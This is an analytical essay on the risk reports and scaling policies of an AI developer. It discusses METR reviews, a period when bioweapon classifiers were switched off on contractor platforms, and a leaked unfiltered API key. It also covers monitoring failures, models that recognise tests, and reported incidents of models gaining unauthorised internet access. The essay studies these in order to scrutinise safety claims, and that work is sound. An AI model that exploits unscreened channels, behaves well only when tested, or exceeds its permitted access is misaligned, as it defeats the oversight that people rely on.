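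Questionnaires and interviews share some weaknesses with the 16-person survey, since the evaluator depends on what the company's employees notice and choose to mention. But outsiders can choose the questions and follow up on vague answers, whichever conclusion those answers favor. They can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. METR suggested in its May review tracking how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models, and how much they spend on the inputs to AI research.

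Between August and October 2026, METR tried to measure acceleration directly. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

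This method doesn't use an imaginary junior employee as a proxy for acceleration, but it relies on another uncertain premise about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80%. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, below Anthropic's threshold of two. The same calculation at the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so even this much more detailed evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Measuring the pace of progress also detects acceleration only after it has begun, whereas a capability test is supposed to give warning beforehand.

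Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, which is still better than having only the company's word.

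METR's verdicts have become more tentative. In its November summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. When the verdict is this uncertain, a developer can't rely on the model's inability alone, and also has to explain what would stop the model from causing harm if the verdict is wrong.

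## Arguments that oversight and safeguards contain an AI model's risk

Anthropic's risk reports also describe what is supposed to stop its models from causing a catastrophe. The company argues that its safeguards keep people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its tests and monitoring would expose a model with dangerous aims of its own.

### Filters against weapons misuse

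In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low". The rating depended on several safeguards. Blocking classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations with the main model, were meant to stop it from helping with such weapons. Red teamers looked for weaknesses in the classifiers by trying to get past them, and Anthropic offered bounties to outsiders who succeeded. Access controls limited who could use the models without these protections.

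Red teaming and bounties measure how often a classifier fails when it is running. They can't show that it runs on every conversation. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that pass through the classifiers and *m* is the share of those that the classifiers miss, then

share of harmful requests that get through = *cm* + (1 − *c*).

Suppose the classifiers screen 99% of harmful requests and miss 1 in 1,000 of those they screen. About 1.1% of harmful requests then get through, eleven times as many as the tests would suggest, and even perfect classifiers would only reduce this to 1%. If people with bad intentions seek out an unscreened channel, that channel can carry a small share of all traffic but a large share of harmful requests.

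The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards that the company disclosed in August. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. The company conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red teamer.

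The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records that might have revealed the problem. The February report had missed this common-cause failure because, as Anthropic later wrote, the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The Therac-25's analysts had similarly left programming errors out of their analysis.

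Anthropic then searched the raw transcripts for misuse by running one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations about knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

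That is fairly good evidence that no ordinary contractor misused the models in an obvious way. It is weaker evidence about the red teamers, who held the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could have got. If one in twenty of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed every case about a fifth of the time. The search also relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful content. It flagged hundreds of exercises, so it clearly recognised some. Counting the exercises it failed to flag would help estimate how much real misuse it could have missed.

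Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". The search found no harm, but the company wrote that finding the gap made it think there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In the terms Ord and colleagues used for particle colliders, Anthropic raised its estimate of the chance that its argument was flawed.

The same platforms had failed before. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

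Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have defeated the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than gotten a request past them. He also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and he doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could do. If he is right, Anthropic's own red teaming and bounties may have understated *m*, the share of requests that the classifiers miss when they are running.

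### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's August report also assesses whether a model might cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, for example by undermining safety research or decisions within a major government. It defines misalignment broadly. A model's processing counts as misaligned, even if no one can see it, if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow.

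Anthropic divides the risk it covers among three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

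The company then makes eight claims, most of which say that one or more of these factors are low.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | How it relies on Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic has seen no sign of hidden aims behind the known misbehaviour |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Training or tests would have revealed it |
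| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | As for pervasive misalignment, but with less confidence |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would give itself away before it succeeded |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Even a thoroughly misaligned model would struggle to act unseen |
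| 7 | The list of eight routes to catastrophe is good enough | Very little, since it concerns whether the list is complete |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Less directly, since it mostly concerns people's means and motives |

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. If Claim 1 failed, finding no evidence of misalignment wouldn't be much evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would therefore fail too.

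The support for Claim 3 shows how this dependence works. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models are pervasively misaligned. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic thinks the four reasons together make it "very unlikely". But like Littlewood and Wright's two lines of evidence, the reasons may share a flaw. The first two both depend on the premise that misalignment would have been visible, so they would be weaker if Claim 1 were false.

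Part of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from the reasoning that models write out as they work. Anthropic disclosed that training errors had repeatedly allowed this reasoning to affect the models' rewards, in about 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may less accurately reflect what the model is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that the errors substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning. The company had previously thought it had removed almost all such errors, but later found more.

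### One premise in several factors

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's division of the risk into factors an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition but helps only if someone can estimate the factors. They are harder to estimate because Claim 1 affects more than one of them.

The numbers in this example are invented. If Claim 1 is true, the chance that a model is pervasively misaligned is 1 in 1,000, and safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If Claim 1 is false, the chance is 1 in 20, and safeguards would fail to prevent 90% of the harm. An analyst who treats Claim 1 as certain multiplies 1 in 1,000 by 10% and gets an expected harm of 0.01% of the possible harm.

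A more careful analyst allows a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false and averages each factor. The average chance of misalignment is then 0.59% and the average unmitigated share is 18%, which multiply to about 0.11%. But this is still too low, because the two factors are high in the same cases. The correct calculation is

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00459,

or about 0.46%. That is more than four times the careful analyst's figure and 46 times the figure from accepting Claim 1.

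Anthropic's formula can still give the right answer if the last factor is the share of harm left unmitigated when the misalignment exists. In this example, Claim 1 has an 85% chance of being false for a pervasively misaligned model, so the unmitigated share is 78% rather than 18%. Mowshowitz makes essentially this objection to Claim 6. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic would already have been badly wrong about its ability to detect problems, so he would not expect its safeguards to work either. He acknowledges that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

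The argument for Claim 5 has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in a hundred is 99.4%. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitoring can't detect this kind of attempt at all, the figure falls to 89.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 90%. The classifier gap was an extreme case, since the blocking classifiers had no chance to catch anything in 133 million exchanges.

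Mowshowitz also doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it didn't stand out, monitoring could detect it without anyone realising it was dangerous.

Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe involve a model doing harm on purpose, and the report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz points to recent failures at OpenAI, where he thinks most of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do. He adds that answers to eight dangers are good evidence about a ninth only if they weren't designed with those eight in mind.

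### Models that can tell they are being tested

The alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests how a model behaves and looks for signs of bad aims, is one of the main supports for Claim 3. The assessment is informative only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, puts that premise in doubt.

Anthropic had addressed the problem before, in its February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, where the third claim was that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. METR recommended a deeper investigation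 of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that models might obscure.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. As with METR's later review of the 16-person survey, evidence from outside the company's argument supported much of its conclusion.

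In August Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, though it listed as a limitation that the model might be more aware than it believed. Mowshowitz replies that awareness could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model acts much the same whether or not it recognises a test, so its awareness has little effect on the results. The testers need to know how a misaligned model would act in the same test.

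For example, suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and a well-behaved model passes their tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.3%. If half of misaligned models would recognise the tests and therefore pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 2.6%. The tests still help, but the remaining chance of misalignment is about nine times as high as in the first case. Testers can measure how often the models they have recognise tests, but if those models are well behaved, the results may not show how a misaligned model would respond.

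### Would anyone have noticed?

Claim 1 is about a model's ability to hide misbehaviour, but even if it is true, misbehaviour can go undetected because nobody looks for it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the incidents only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether the company can be sure it would notice a model going badly wrong.

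US Representative Greg Casar had also demanded information, and Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the set contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

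The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but there were only four. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

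The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March. It occurred in a test without the model's usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't contradict METR's point that public use had gone smoothly. But it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for months, which makes the absence of known incidents less reassuring.

None of this shows that Claim 1 is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier documents, so they count as known misalignment and bear more directly on Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The evidence on Claim 2 was still incomplete. Claude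 Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and in September Anthropic was still planning its alignment assessment of those transcripts.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but the higher rating was meant to reflect uncertainty. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft against internal documents and messages, wrote that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

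Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the lowest rating Anthropic could have given, and he leans towards "medium". He notes that Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". Since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, it is hard to see how the arguments could support "very low" overall. The arguments also left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumed they were the best Anthropic could find and had expected better.

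Raising the rating is a reasonable response to doubts about an argument, but it doesn't make the doubtful premise more likely to be true. How far to raise it depends on the size of the doubt. With the invented numbers for pervasive misalignment, a 10% doubt about Claim 1 multiplies the risk by 46, and a 1% doubt by about 5.5. Mowshowitz doesn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, so readers can't tell whether moving up one label covers either increase.

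The same rating change can also reflect very different situations. Anthropic raised its February weapons rating from "very low" to "low" after learning that a premise was false, but it raised its misalignment rating by the same step while still thinking its premises were probably true. It could make the weapons premise true by running the classifiers on the feedback platforms. It can't do the same for the premise that models lack covert capabilities, so it needs better evidence for that premise or an argument that works without it.

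Outside reviewers can help only if they have enough information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning, but they would have trouble finding something its writers had overlooked, such as the feedback platforms in February.

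Claude Mythos 5 had access to more of Anthropic's records, though The Next Web reports that its review began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model. The review found the misalignment section largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without that incident.

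## Arguments for responsible scaling of AI

Anthropic's risk reports assess models it has already built, but people also disagree about whether a company that fears a catastrophe should build such models at all. In 2023, several people who took the danger seriously argued that it could, under a responsible scaling policy that lets the company keep making its models more capable but requires it to test them for dangerous abilities along the way and pause if a model reaches a capability threshold before the matching safeguards are ready.

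### The argument in 2023

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) estimated a 10% to 90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, if developers built very powerful AI soon using their approach at the time. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he feared that campaigning for an immediate pause would produce only a partial one. He expected a conditional pause to win much wider support, because people who thought the danger remote could still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy.

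In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's first responsible scaling policy, described how such policies could lead to a good outcome. In this scenario, companies adopt the policies voluntarily and governments then make them compulsory. While models are weak, tests show that they couldn't take over even if they tried. By the time models might be able to, researchers have learned to read a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden bad aims. If they haven't, the rules block further scaling until they do. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

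In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023), who works on AI risk management, argued that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management and understated the danger. If developers couldn't rule out a 1% chance of extinction, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name. He suggested calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

The argument for responsible scaling starts from the pessimistic premises that powerful AI may arrive soon, that it may be dangerous, and that some developers will be reckless. But it also depends on four optimistic premises: that tests give warning in time, that safeguards can be ready by then, that the company will keep its commitment to pause if they aren't, and that a careful company's participation lowers the total risk.

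### Warning from tests

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in computing power, so that Anthropic would have warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out standard ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It also dropped the fixed buffer because it couldn't confidently predict, with its methods, how much more computing power would take a model over a threshold.

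Test results became harder to interpret as models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and trials like this take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

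Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 anyway, as a precaution. The tests therefore gave enough warning for a company willing to act without certainty. Hubinger's account also depends on governments acting, and an ambiguous result is unlikely to persuade them. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Companies would have had to reach that line before they imposed serious risk, but only once the evidence was strong enough to win support for global action.

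### Time to build safeguards

Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because it got teams across the company to work together on the classifiers. The contractor platforms that ran without blocking classifiers until April 2026 were a gap in that work. The policy's next level of safeguards was much harder to reach. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed thieves. RAND has described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work to similar effect.

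A forecast of slow AI progress is an optimistic premise in a plan for finishing safeguards, because slower progress leaves more time to finish them. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic said in its first roadmap that automated AI research could arrive as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by then, but its target date for a broad improvement in security was July 2027. If automated research arrived in early 2027, the security work would still be unfinished.

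Even a moderate error in a forecast can use up a safety margin. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a safeguard and expects its models to reach the threshold in 24, which leaves six months to spare. If the models reach it in 16 months, two thirds of the expected time, the safeguard will be two months late.

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if transformative AI came within a few years, it wasn't realistic to expect adequate safeguards in time. Under a responsible scaling policy, an AI company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The more likely safeguards are to be late, the more the argument for responsible scaling depends on the company keeping to that pause.

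### The commitment to pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The commitment had always allowed an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

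The table compares these earlier policies with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Keep existing protections, but no promise to meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry | The same, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
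| Competitors | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic clearly leads, or if needed to match rivals that all have strong safeguards | The same |
| Threshold for novel weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes (from March 2025) | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce world-leading experts, for weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

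The new weapons threshold is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would cross the July threshold but not the February one. A model that could not replace a specialist, but gave experts significant help in making a far more damaging weapon, would cross only the February one. Anthropic made this change in May and said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". It may well do so, but a company can also avoid crossing a threshold by redefining it, so readers need to check each change and the reasons for it.

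Anthropic said it dropped the commitment to pause because its test results were too ambiguous to persuade others, governments were moving slowly, and it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky also thought the commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would have required a very expensive pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The premises about tests and about the commitment can therefore fail together, because a company under commercial pressure could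 technically keep its promise by deciding, whenever the evidence is ambiguous, that no model has crossed the threshold.

Some readers accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long because of such a policy. If he is right, the commitment to pause was never a sound reason to think responsible scaling would keep the risk low.

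Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release. In some circumstances Anthropic promises a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk, but the company itself decides whether the argument is strong. He also points out that Anthropic's commitments about competitors don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safety measures.

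GovAI's reviewers were more sympathetic. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that the company would pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep.

Anthropic's record supports a limited version of the premise. The company adopted demanding safeguards when it could, even though the evidence of danger was unclear. It dropped its commitment to pause before its policy required a pause, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

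### Assumptions in company policies

Readers could judge these premises more easily if companies wrote them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions behind its measures against losing control of a model. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for recognising that such measures depend on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave. But it didn't state the assumptions behind particular measures.

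The policies were also vague about halting development if safeguards proved inadequate. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to do so, and eight scored 25% or less. None of the policies defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a reader couldn't tell whether Campos's 1% chance of extinction would be acceptable under any of them.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Campos co-wrote the study, and its criteria build on his earlier work, so the study isn't independent support for his criticism. But it gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, which lets readers check them.

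Several companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, measured danger partly against what other AI models could already do or what competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Each company could then truthfully say that its own models added little risk, even as total risk kept rising.

### Rivals who would build it anyway

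The usual argument for a careful company to build powerful AI is that less careful rivals will build it anyway, so it is better to have someone careful in the lead. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk is 10% if it leads and 20% if it doesn't. The total risk if it joins is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, so joining seems to help.

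But another well-funded competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds four percentage points, the risk rises to 21% and the company has made things worse. Joining lowers the risk only if the extra hurry adds less than three points, which is the company's chance of leading multiplied by how much safer it is than a rival.

| Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The company stays out | 20% |
| It joins, without speeding up the race | 17% |
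| It joins and the faster race adds 4 points | 21% |
| The same, but its safety research also cuts the risk when a rival leads to 18%, before the race effect | 19.6% |
| The race adds 4 points, and the company is less careful than expected, with a 15% risk when it leads | 22.5% |

The last row is important because the company's 10% figure depends on its staying careful even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, but makes no such promise if it leads by only a few weeks and the next company is less careful. A defender would have to estimate how often the company's lead would be large enough for it to slow down, not just how often it would be ahead.

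The claim that rivals will build AI anyway sounds pessimistic, but it is an optimistic premise in this argument. If rivals would have moved more slowly or governments would have stepped in, the company's participation adds more risk than the argument suggests.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people worried about AI would try to solve very hard research problems but treated an agreement to slow down as hopeless. Hubinger's 2023 account is partly open to this criticism, since it describes researchers learning to understand the inner workings of extremely capable models in time. But he also counted on governments to act, and he planned to stop scaling if the research failed.

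Pessimism about coordination can still be correct. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. That is a specific reason to doubt that one company's pause would lead others to pause, though readers can't check it because he doesn't name the companies. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a law could stop them all. One of his critics argued that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, so Anthropic shouldn't treat it as beyond its control.

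### The case for a pause

People who want governments to halt the most advanced AI development often assume the worst about the technology and about companies' promises, but their argument depends on the optimistic assumption that governments could enforce a halt.

Karnofsky (2023) described some ways an AI pause could fail. If only some countries took part, researchers might move to the others. If a ban covered large training runs but not better algorithms or more hardware, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If enforcement were weak, the most cautious people might stop their work while the least cautious continued. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thought an effective worldwide pause unlikely and argued that enforcing one would require global institutions that could make permanent tyranny more likely.

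Suppose again that the risk without a pause is 20%. A pause that holds would reduce it to 5%, but one that fails would raise it to 25% by putting less careful developers in the lead. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of holding is above 25%. If a failed pause would raise the risk to 40%, that threshold rises to 57%. If a failed pause would do no harm, any chance of holding lowers the overall risk. A supporter of a pause therefore needs evidence about both how likely it is to hold and what happens if it fails. If Belrose is right, the 5% for a successful pause is also too low, because it leaves out the danger from the institutions enforcing it.

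Karnofsky thought the details mattered a great deal. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than those of 2023 would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He guessed that an executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next government was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

The argument for responsible scaling relies on governments too. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that good policies could greatly reduce the risk but that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish their safety frameworks. But Karnofsky doesn't think governments have come close to requiring a pause under set conditions.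 In the discussion of his 2026 post, one defender of the original policies wrote that people should now give the argument for responsible scaling less weight, because it depended on regulation that had become extremely unlikely.

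## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

The examples in the last section used an invented 20% risk of catastrophe. Real estimates range from under 3% to over 90%. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

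An argument for a high estimate can have the same flaw as an argument for a low one, in reverse. Suppose a pundit predicts that the river town will flood next spring even if the rain is normal, the concrete is perfect and the council maintains the wall, because the gate has rusted open. Despite these three concessions, the argument fails if the gate in fact closes. It depends on the premise about the gate, which is pessimistic, meaning that if it is false, the risk is smaller than the argument suggests.

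### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and can predict what gaining power would let them do. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

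| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
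| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises have the lowest probabilities, so raising them could increase the result most. Making either one certain would multiply the result by two and a half, while making the sixth certain would barely change it. Carlsmith put the third at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

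If a reader accepts Carlsmith's other four numbers but puts these two premises at 80% each, the result is about 21%. At 20% each, it is about 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried high and low values himself, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

He also called his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases like this.

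In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, but doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80% would be enough to reach it. He had already told a critic that he was thinking of revising that premise, because in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often go on to take over.

AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 65% for the first premise now looks too low. But raising it to 95% would increase the original estimate to only 7.5%. A much higher estimate requires disagreeing with Carlsmith about what happens once such systems exist.

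### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates put his chance of passing the last two at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate a more general mistake. People can make almost any event look unlikely by listing the stages leading to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. They often don't revise their views enough at the later stages, although a candidate who has survived four rounds is probably stronger than he first seemed. They may also overlook other routes to the same event. And because they are reluctant to give any stage a probability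 near 100%, adding stages drives the product towards zero.

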